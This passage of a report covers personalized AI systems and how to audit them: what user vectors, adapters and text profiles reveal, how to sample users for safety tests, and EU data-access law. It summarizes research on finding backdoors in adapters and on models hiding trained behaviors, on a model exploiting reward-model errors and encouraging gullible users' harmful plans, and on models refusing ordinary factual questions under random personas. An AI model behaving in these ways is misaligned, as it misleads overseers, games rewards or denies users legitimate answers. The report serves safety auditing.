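Rotating the vectors changes their numbers but hides no information, because a classifier trained on rotated vectors learns rotated boundaries. In *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) trained a film recommender on a million ratings by 6,040 people. They then trained a small network to predict each person's gender and age group, which the recommender had never received, from the vector alone.

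With 50 numbers per user, the network predicted gender correctly for 77.8% of people, compared with 71.7% for always guessing "male". It placed 44.9% of people in the correct one of seven age groups, compared with 34.7% for always guessing the largest group. These gains are modest, and an attacker would need the true gender or age of some users to train on, but a company often has that data.

Resheff and colleagues also prove that if a vector predicts a user's choices well enough, it must contain information about attributes related to those choices, such as age. Suppose a user's choice between two films has one bit of uncertainty, like a coin toss, and knowing the user's age would reduce that to 0.7 bits. Predictions unrelated to age could supply at most 0.7 bits of information about the choice. If the system's predictions supply more, they must contain information about age, and so must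 the vector used to make them. But if knowing the user's age reduced the uncertainty only to 0.99 bits, the predictions would have to be almost perfect for the theorem to apply.

Their remedy is adversarial training. While the recommender learns, a second network tries to guess gender and age from the vectors. Each training step moves a user's vector in a direction that improves the recommendations and makes the guesses worse:

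new vector = old vector − α × (gradient of recommendation loss − λ × gradient of guessing loss)

Here α is the step size and λ sets how strongly the training hides the attributes. With 10 numbers per user and λ = 1, the classifier's accuracy fell to that of always picking the largest group, and several other kinds of classifier did no better. With 50 numbers and the same λ, however, the treatment failed for unexplained reasons, and the classifier got gender right 86% of the time, more often than before the treatment.

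Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, found that adversarial training removed only some of the information about gender from user vectors. Their recommender computes each vector from a person's history, as VPL does from preference pairs. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of women and men whose gender was predicted correctly, so random guessing scores 50%. The recommendation score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

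| Data | Gender guessed, ordinary training | Gender guessed, adversarial training | Recommendation score, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 71% | 57% | 0.621 → 0.593 |
| Music | 72% | 61% | 0.211 → 0.206 |

Most of the loss in quality came from training for longer. When Ganhör and colleagues also trained the ordinary recommender to the end, it scored 0.591 and 0.206. They also found that a new classifier, trained after the recommender was finished, predicted gender more accurately than the network used during training. A provider that wants to show it has removed an attribute therefore needs to test the vectors with newly trained classifiers.

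These results come from recommender vectors. Ruth's embedding would come from her choices between texts, which might reveal other things, such as her profession. An auditor could also train a classifier to predict a trait more relevant to safety, such as whether a user tends to reward flattery. If the classifier succeeded, the vector would contain that information, but the language model might not use it. If the vectors had collapsed, with no active units, the classifier would have no information about the user to detect.

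### What an adapter's weights reveal

An adapter's B and A matrices have the same rotational freedom as a user's vector. Researchers avoid this problem by multiplying the matrices and studying the resulting change in the model's weights.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained 38 adapters for a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Some were fine-tuned on good answers in the ordinary way, and others were trained using DPO with reversed labels to prefer either the more harmful or the less helpful answer. A simple classifier separated the groups without error using measures of the size, shape and direction of the weight changes. The adapters trained toward harm complied with 27% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11% for the ordinary ones.

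The classifier failed on adapters made by a different method, which writes a direction into the weights without training. It rated all of them healthier than every DPO adapter. Those adapters also made the model produce gibberish, so the failure might not extend to other methods that work. A provider that trains all its users' adapters in one way could avoid this problem. But the tests had only two to five adapters per group, and Paul built each bad adapter on purpose. If Ruth's adapter drifted, it would do so through ordinary messages, and nobody has shown that the classifier would detect that.

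Other studies have tried to find out what an adapter learned, and most did better by running the adapted model than by reading the adapter's weights. *W2T* (2026) reports that weights alone do reveal some attributes of the training data and how well an adapter will perform. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) tried to identify the subject each of 36 adapters had been trained on, from five options such as medicine or code. Rane identified 42% correctly using measures of the weights, which was not clearly better than the 20% expected by chance, and 64% using the adapted models' answers to 200 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a morning routine.

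Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a secret phrase. A script turned each weight change into a page listing the words it affected most, and a language model read the page. Where fine-tuning had changed all the weights, this method caught 40 of 47 backdoored models and falsely flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. It caught none of the 48 backdoored adapters. When the page instead listed how the model's predictions changed on six example tasks, the same language model caught 41 of the 48.

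In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a written description of an adapter's contents, which is closer to what Ruth would want. Each adapter encoded an instruction document for an AI agent, and the goal was to reconstruct the document from the adapter.

| Study | What it looked for | Best result from weights | Best result from running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
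| Rane | Subject of the training data | 42% | 64% |
| Bulut | Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Swadha and colleagues | Instructions in the original document | 27% | 44% |

The 44% applies to adapters that had stored the document's text. The trained writers recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions when training had used only answers shaped by the document. An adapter like OPPU's is trained on Ruth's own text, so it might reproduce pieces of her messages. Its training data never included a description of her, so recovering one would probably be as hard as recovering the instructions from answers alone.

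A model can also learn to describe what fine-tuning has done to it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a known behavior, such as playing down fire risks. They trained a single adapter that makes any of these copies state its behavior when asked. With ten guesses per model, an auditing agent using this adapter identified the hidden behavior in 59% of trials on 56 new models trained not to confess, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

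This suits a provider with many users, because the provider has to train the introspection adapter only once for each base model. But the answers can leave out the most important information. On a model trained to exploit the errors of reward models, the tool revealed 16 of 52 learned behaviors and never the goal behind them. The test models also had much more pronounced behaviors than Ruth's adapter is likely to have.

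### Profiles a user can read and correct

Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, argue for storing user profiles as text, which avoids the problem of reading an embedding. "Scrutable" means that a user can inspect the record and change it. A person could read a short profile, delete anything wrong and take it to another service, and the system would depend less on guesses from clicks.

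Ramos and colleagues (2024) built such a recommender in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*. One language model writes a profile from a person's reviews, and a second predicts ratings from that profile and an item's title. On films, its typical error was 0.94 stars, compared with 0.93 for matrix factorization, so the readable version was almost as accurate. They note that the readable version is much slower, and that most profiles listed only things the person likes because the average review gave four stars out of five. Such a profile wouldn't record that Ruth dislikes reassurance.

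Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, apply the idea to reward models. Their system, PLUS, has a summarizer that writes a short text about the user from past conversations, and a reward model that reads this summary along with each answer. A good summary is by definition one that helps the reward model predict the user's choices. After the summarizer has written a whole summary, it receives

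log sigmoid(r(chosen, summary) − r(rejected, summary))

Suppose a summary saying that Ruth likes short, blunt answers gives the curt reply a lead of 2 points. The summarizer's score is then −0.13. A summary saying that she values helpful answers might give no lead, for a score of −0.69. Reinforcement learning makes summaries like the first more likely. Training then holds the summarizer fixed while the reward model learns from the new summaries, and keeps alternating between the two.

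The table shows the share of choices predicted with a small reward model. The first column uses the toy dataset about cats and dogs. For "new pets", Nam and colleagues tested the same systems on users who prefer rabbits or birds. The last two columns use the simulated users from VPL's tests.

| Method | Pets | New pets | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 44% | 50% | 58% | 54% |
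| VPL | 100% | 45% | 58% | 54% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 100% | 73% | 60% | 57% |
| Summaries from an untrained summarizer | 96% | 86% | 60% | 57% |
| PLUS | 100% | 94% | 69% | 62% |
| The user's true preference in words | 100% | 100% | 69% | 71% |

VPL learned to distinguish cat lovers from dog lovers perfectly, but its vectors were useless for a rabbit lover. A text summary can name an animal that never appeared in training, and the reward model can still use the word. Training the summarizer also helped. With summaries from GPT-4o, a far larger model without this training, the reward model was only 59% accurate when there were two types of user. An untrained summarizer described one cat lover as someone who prefers short, factual information.

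PLUS did less well with real people. In new conversations from PRISM participants whose data it was trained on, it predicted 62.9% of choices, compared with 60.4% for VPL and 59.8% for a single reward model shared by all users. For participants outside the training data, all the personalized reward models predicted poorly.

Nam and colleagues nevertheless report that summaries helped GPT-4o answer new users. GPT-4o answered two prompts for each of 308 unseen participants, with and without the summary. The answers with the summary won 72% of the comparisons, and 69% with GPT-4.1. GPT-4o may be better than a small reward model at interpreting an unfamiliar description.

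Another reward model, not the participants, judged the answers. It was trained on what participants had said in a survey about the assistant they wanted. The baseline was GPT-4o without any summary, so the 72% doesn't show how much of the benefit came from training the summarizer.

PLUS has a clear advantage over VPL for auditing because it summarizes each user in words. If a user's choices favor helpfulness over honesty, the summary could include that, and a provider could search its records for such statements. VPL would store the same tendency somewhere in 512 numbers. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their summaries, but they didn't test the effects.

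### Joining text and embeddings

Recommenders that rank millions of items still need vectors, because comparing vectors is fast. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes BLUE, which produces both a text profile and a vector for each user. A language model writes several candidate profiles from a person's purchases, and a fixed embedding model turns each into a vector. A profile gets a higher reward if its vector is close to the vector of the next item the person bought and far from those of other items. The reward is also higher if the language model can pick out that item from a list after reading the profile. Training favors the candidates whose reward is above the average for that user.

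Tan, Zhai and colleagues trained the profile writer on clothing reviews and tested it on books, electronics, sports goods and local businesses. It outperformed the competing methods whether or not they also trained the embedding model. The profiles also helped a language model answer questions about what the person would buy next.

However, only part of the record is readable. One of BLUE's two vectors for each user combines the profile with the ten latest purchases, so correcting the profile would leave the purchases in place. BLUE's reward also favors profiles that predict behavior, whether or not they are true. PLUS has the same weakness, since its summarizer learns to call Ruth impatient if that improves the predictions, even if she isn't.

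### When the profile is invented

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often models make unsupported claims about users. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, such as an occupation and a hobby, and set six tasks, including choosing a birthday gift and describing the person's apartment. An independent model then classified 143,616 claims from the answers, marking a claim as unsupported if it had no basis in the three facts or relied on a stereotype. In a check of 400 claims, the model and a human agreed on whether the claim was unsupported 95% of the time.

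Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were unsupported. The rate was higher for people who fit a stereotype, such as a female nurse who does yoga, than for people who defied one (45% against 37%). It ranged from 27% when models chose a gift to 59% when they described an apartment. Describing an unseen apartment requires invention, so the overall rate probably exaggerates how often a model would invent things when asked only to summarize a user. The unsupported claims in the gift task are harder to excuse, because a model can choose a gift based on a stated hobby.

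Asking the model to check its own claims is unreliable. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the independent judge classed 49% of them as unsupported. Across the 12 models, those that reported less invention tended to invent more, though with so few models this could be chance. In a small pilot over eight rounds of conversation, most models kept adding inferred attributes, and the fastest almost never removed any. The pilot had only two fictional users, and the models were instructed to keep earlier attributes.

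Ruth could catch such inventions in a profile but not in a vector. In *Representation Fidelity*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) propose a more systematic check, in which a person writes a self-description and an auditor compares it with the record behind a decision. They tried this on loan applications, with 30,000 synthetic self-descriptions. For an assistant, the check would show what the profile got wrong and what it left out.

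### When a correction changes nothing

Even a true and readable profile can mislead its reader about how the system uses it. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) repeated the work of Ramos and colleagues and got nearly the same accuracy. They then changed a profile from liking romantic comedies to liking crime and mystery thrillers, and had the model re-rate 330 romance, action and crime titles.

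Ratings for all three genres rose by about the same amount, 0.07 stars on average, and the crime titles' share of the top 50 went from 28% to 30%. A user who made this edit would see much the same recommendations. Changing the model's internal activations directly made a probe of the user's apparent taste switch from romance to crime with near certainty, but it moved the crime titles' average rank by less than one place.

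Mamie and van den Bergh trace this to the training. The model learned to predict ratings for items that people had already chosen, which mainly required information about how generously each person rates. It did little or no better than chance at picking out one item a person had liked from 99 they had never tried, and worse than a list of the most popular items. A conventional recommender trained to rank items did much better, so the profile format may not be at fault. BLUE trains its profiles for ranking and might pass the same editing test.

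An assistant responds to a profile in its prompt, but the sycophancy experiments showed effects that a user could hardly have predicted by reading the profile.

### What EU law lets a user see

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. That almost certainly includes both a vector stored under Ruth's account and her adapter. Article 15 lets her ask the provider for a copy of the data, and ask why it processes the data, where the data came from, who receives it and how long it will be kept.

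For P-RLHF, the copy could be a file of 40,960 numbers. Article 12 requires the provider to communicate in an intelligible form, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly. The file would reproduce the data faithfully, but Ruth could learn nothing from it. The regulation doesn't specify what a provider must add to make such a record intelligible.

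She might also want to know how the system uses the vector. Article 15 gives a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but that right is clearest for decisions, such as refusing a loan, that are made without human involvement and have legal or similarly serious effects. It may not cover a curt answer about a painkiller.

In 2025 the court applied this right in the case of a woman who had been refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A provider could do something similar for Ruth by showing her the model's answers with her vector and with the generic embedding.

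The GDPR also lets people correct inaccurate data. Ruth can point to a wrong sentence in a profile, but to correct a vector she would have to show that a number with no fixed meaning is inaccurate. She would probably do better to ask the provider to delete the vector.

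## Testing a model that answers each user differently

A safety benchmark gives a model a single score for its answers to a fixed set of questions, such as 1% harmful. If the answers depend on the user, that 1% could mean that every user gets harmful answers to 1% of their requests, or that 2% of users get harmful answers to half of their requests and the rest get none. With a million users, that 2% would be 20,000 people. A benchmark run with no vector, adapter or profile loaded measures only the answers given to someone the system has no data on.

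### How many users to test

Suppose the model behaves unsafely for a share p of users, and the test always reveals this when it includes one of them. The chance that n randomly chosen users include none of them is

(1 − p)^n

If 2% of users are affected and the developer tests 50 users chosen at random, the chance that none of them is affected is 0.98^50, or 36%. For a 95% chance of including at least one affected user, the developer needs to test at least log(0.05) / log(0.98) = 148.3 users, which rounds up to 149.

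| Share of users affected | Chance that 50 users include none | Users needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, if tests on 50 users show no problem, nearly 6% of all users could still be affected. Even a 2% share is worth worrying about, because the model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to encourage gullible users' harmful plans when only 2% of users were gullible.

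An affected user's model will probably misbehave only some of the time. If it does so on one question in ten, a five-question test has a 41% chance of catching it, and the developer needs 365 users and 1,825 answers. With one question per user, the developer needs 1,497 users but only 1,497 answers. Testing many users briefly is therefore better than testing a few thoroughly when loading another user takes little time or compute.

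This assumes a random sample of real users. Volunteers may differ from the people at risk, and invented users may leave them out. A developer who can guess which users are at risk needs far fewer tests. If the affected 2% of users all belong to a tenth of users that the developer can identify, one in five people in that group is affected, and 14 tests are enough.

### What auditors of web search learned

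Two people who enter the same search can get different results for reasons unrelated to who they are. Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating ‘filter bubble’* covers a study in which DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, reported large differences between people's Google results. Google's Danny Sullivan replied that results differ "usually for non-personalized reasons", such as location, language and time.

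An auditor can use control accounts to separate the effect of personalization from noise. Two identical accounts make the same search at the same moment, and any difference between their results is noise. A third account, which differs from them in one respect, makes the same search at the same time. In a hypothetical case where 5% of results differ between the identical accounts and 8% differ between them and the third account, personalization explains about 3 percentage points.

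Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues developed a method of this kind for Google in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013). They recruited people with real Google accounts through an online marketplace for small jobs. After controlling for noise, they found that 11.7% of results differed because of personalization. They also created artificial accounts to look for the causes. According to a summary by Briggsby, a search marketing blog, only two of the factors they tested had a measurable effect: being logged in to Google and the user's IP address, which reveals their approximate location.

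*Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (2018) used each participant as their own control. A browser extension ran each of 105 searches simultaneously in an ordinary window and an incognito window, which doesn't use the person's cookies. The study measured personalization as the difference between the two pages of results, giving more weight to results near the top. This comparison isolates the effect of cookies, but it can't detect personalization by location because both windows share one. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues also compared two feeds for the same person.

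Auditors have also built artificial users with different browsing habits and political leanings and had them enter the same election searches every day. Google favored sites that a user had visited before, but generally not sites that shared the user's politics. A difference between two users' results therefore doesn't show which of their traits caused it.

Most of this method works for language models. The auditor asks the same question at the same time, changes one thing about the user and includes identical controls. Search auditors also have to prevent one search from affecting the next, and auditors of an assistant with memory face the same problem. The assistant may store a test question about painkillers and use it in later answers, so each question should start from a fresh copy of the user's record.

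Search results are lists of links that a program can match exactly, but a language model usually words its answer differently each time, even for the same user. The auditor therefore has to choose something to look for, such as a refusal or a warning, and ask the same question repeatedly. Suppose Ruth's painkiller answer lacks the warning in 12 of 200 runs with her vector and 4 of 200 with the generic embedding. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. In a test of 149 users, about seven would show such a gap even if the vectors had no effect, so the auditor should retest any flagged user on newly generated answers.

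### Swapping the vector

A system with user embeddings is well suited to this kind of test because a user's vector is another input. The developer runs the safety questions with the generic embedding, then again with each sampled user's vector. The weights, prompt and sampling settings stay fixed, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from the vector. Testing the generic embedding and 149 users on 100 questions produces 15,000 answers.

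The developer should begin with a question whose answer should change with the user's vector, such as one that Ruth would want answered briefly. If the answers don't change, the embeddings may have collapsed, and the safety comparison would be meaningless.

A random sample shows how common a problem is among current users. To find rare problems, the developer can also try vectors far from the generic embedding, or points between users that future users might occupy. With P-RLHF's individual vectors, it can increase a single user's offset step by step:

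generic embedding + s × Ruth's offset, with s = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5

If the warning disappears only at s = 1.5, Ruth still gets it today, but further training on the same taste might remove it. The developer could also have a program search for the vector that makes an unsafe answer most likely. That vector might be unlike any real user's, so the developer would need to check how close the stored vectors are to it.

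For some designs, a developer can check every possible user with a few calculations. In LoRe, for example, each user's reward is a weighted average of the shared reward functions. If three shared functions score an answer about the painkiller 0.5, 1.2 and 0.1 points higher with the warning than without it, the difference for every user lies between 0.1 and 1.2, so no set of weights can reverse the ranking. If the third difference were −0.4 instead, enough weight on that function would reverse the ranking, and the developer could search the stored weights for users whose rankings are reversed.

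This guarantee covers only how the reward ranks those two answers, not what a language model trained on that reward will write. The guarantee doesn't apply to PReF, whose weights can be negative, or to P-RLHF, whose vectors pass through the whole network. For those systems, finding that thousands of vectors are safe doesn't prove that the ones in between are safe.

Lei and colleagues ran a version of this test on an image generator. No one seems to have published an equivalent test of refusals in a language model with learned user embeddings, although a developer with such a model could run one in an afternoon.

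### Testing adapters one at a time

The developer can also load a user's adapter, ask the safety questions, and compare the answers with the ones the model gives without it. As with vectors, testing 149 randomly chosen adapters gives a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 2% of users.

A developer that finds a bad embedding can look for users with similar vectors, retrain the shared weights and repeat the test on everyone in the sample. If each user has a separate adapter instead, and 20,000 of a million are bad, finding one doesn't identify the other 19,999. To find them all, the developer would have to test every adapter, which takes 100 million answers at 100 questions each. It could first use the adapters' weights to decide which to test, but the methods for reading weights have so far worked mainly on adapters that researchers made bad on purpose.

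Results also go out of date when adapters train on new messages, so the developer would need a new sample each time. It might be better to run a short test whenever an adapter finishes training and keep the previous version if the new one fails. However, training takes only 7 seconds for the quickest OPPU users, so even a short test could take longer than the training.

### Swapping the profile

A profile is the easiest record for an outsider to swap, because anyone who can write a prompt can describe a different user in it. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of swap with factual questions, whose right answers don't depend on who asks. They took up to 1,000 questions from each of five public datasets and removed any that either of two classifiers labeled subjective. They then put a short description of the person asking, which they call an inquiry persona,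 before each question.

Some personas matched the question's topic, such as a trainee in biological rhythm research for a question about where a pioneer of that field studied medicine. Others, such as an aspiring shipbroker, were chosen at random from a public collection. A system prompt also instructed the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. The table shows accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe.

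| Model | No persona | Persona that suits the question | Random persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40% | 48% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45% | 48% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 | 48% | 46% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49% | 51% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45% | 48% | 42% |

A random persona lowered accuracy for all six models, and Claude 3 Sonnet lost 55% of its correct answers. The effects were mostly smaller on the other datasets. Neither kind of persona significantly changed any model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

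The models often declined to answer, which helps explain how Claude 3 Sonnet could do worse than random guessing. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which a random persona changed whether the model's answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know the answer to a question it had answered without the persona. One model told a professional swimmer that a question about the inventor of the hovercraft didn't seem related to their background. In another case, a model refused to tell a safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli and warned against illegal activities.

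The researchers also wrote personas that differed in expertise, reading level and trust. With no persona, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 32% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Describing the user as skeptical or credulous roughly halved its accuracy, to 16% and 15% respectively.

These models are old, and the newer ones in the study generally varied less. The system prompt also reduced the variation. A random persona changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA by 22% without the system prompt and by 0.3% with it. The study measured correctness rather than harm, but a developer could replace the factual questions with safety questions and keep the rest of the design.

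To decide whether a change was real, Akpinar and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores questions that the model gets right both times or wrong both times. Suppose a profile makes 60 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right. The test statistic is

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the profile probably made the model less accurate. The same calculation works for refusals, and for vectors and adapters. For profiles, it also helps to run the questions with someone else's description, as the SycoDrift study did, to find out whether this user's details matter or any personal text would have the same effect.

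### What a score for fit leaves out

Some benchmarks take the user into account, but they measure whether the system gives people what they want. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met those requirements and one that avoided them. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher.

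Human evaluators rated both answers for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, which included being free of harmful content. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rejected answers averaged between 4.3 and 4.7 on these qualities but only about 1.5 on meeting the person's requirements. This design is good for measuring fit, because a reward model can't pass just by picking the answer of higher general quality. But it also prevents the benchmark from revealing a safety problem, since a reward model that would favor the answers Ruth likes even when they omit important warnings could still get a perfect score.

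The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 75.9% of the time in its best subject area. The main tests gave the reward models no information about the user, so that score reflects how much people's requirements overlap with what makes an answer good in general. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the answers, which may have helped it. Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues added users' past questions to the input. It recovered, and often rose above its original level, when a separate model turned those questions into a list of likely requirements.

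A safety benchmark would need pairs of answers in which the one that fits the user better is less safe. For Ruth, one answer would be eight blunt words without the warning, and the other would be long and gentle with it. The benchmark would report how many users' reward models scored the unsafe answer higher, as well as the average accuracy. Ma and colleagues' data has only one question per user, so it can't show whether the errors are concentrated among a few users.

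### Who can run these tests

The provider can run all of these tests. An outsider can put an invented profile in a prompt, but needs the provider's help to swap a stored vector or load someone's adapter. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data if they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission has designated them.

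On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had designated an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. These duties begin in January 2027, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

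It isn't clear how far the rules cover conversations. The designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and the chat function doesn't always search the web. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that most conversations may fall outside the rules. A request to name the candidates in a local election would be covered, but a discussion of whom to vote for might not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including chat, because the Act requires a company to assess risks from systems related to the designated service. If the rules cover only search, Ruth's painkiller question might be covered only when ChatGPT looks up the answer online.

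Article 38 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. An assistant with user embeddings could meet such a requirement by answering with the generic embedding, which would also give outside testers their baseline. But the rule was written for systems that suggest or rank content, so it may not apply to an assistant that composes personalized answers.

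Article 40 lets independent researchers, including those at nonprofits, get data that is already public on the service's interface. That won't help much with an assistant, since conversations are private. The article also lets researchers affiliated with a research institution apply for internal data to study risks such as those to public health, minors and mental well-being. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that a national regulator has 80 working days to respond to an application, though it can take longer. The company can ask for changes, but commercial interests aren't an automatic reason to refuse. Researchers may have to analyze the data in a secure system without taking a copy.

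This route opened on October 29, 2025 and has been slow to produce results. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, applied in the first week for data on whether Google's AI-written summaries keep people from visiting websites. By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly about social media, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

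Even a successful application might not let researchers swap vectors. The Act never defines "data", as Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier*, and companies tend to interpret the word as aggregated, anonymized datasets they have already defined. A table of average refusal rates would fit that reading, but it would hide the 2% of users a swap test is meant to find. Researchers would need the rates for individual users, or permission to run their own questions with stored vectors. But the answers to new questions aren't data the company already holds. The independent audits may be a better opportunity, because an auditor working inside the company could ask it to run the questions and count the refusals.
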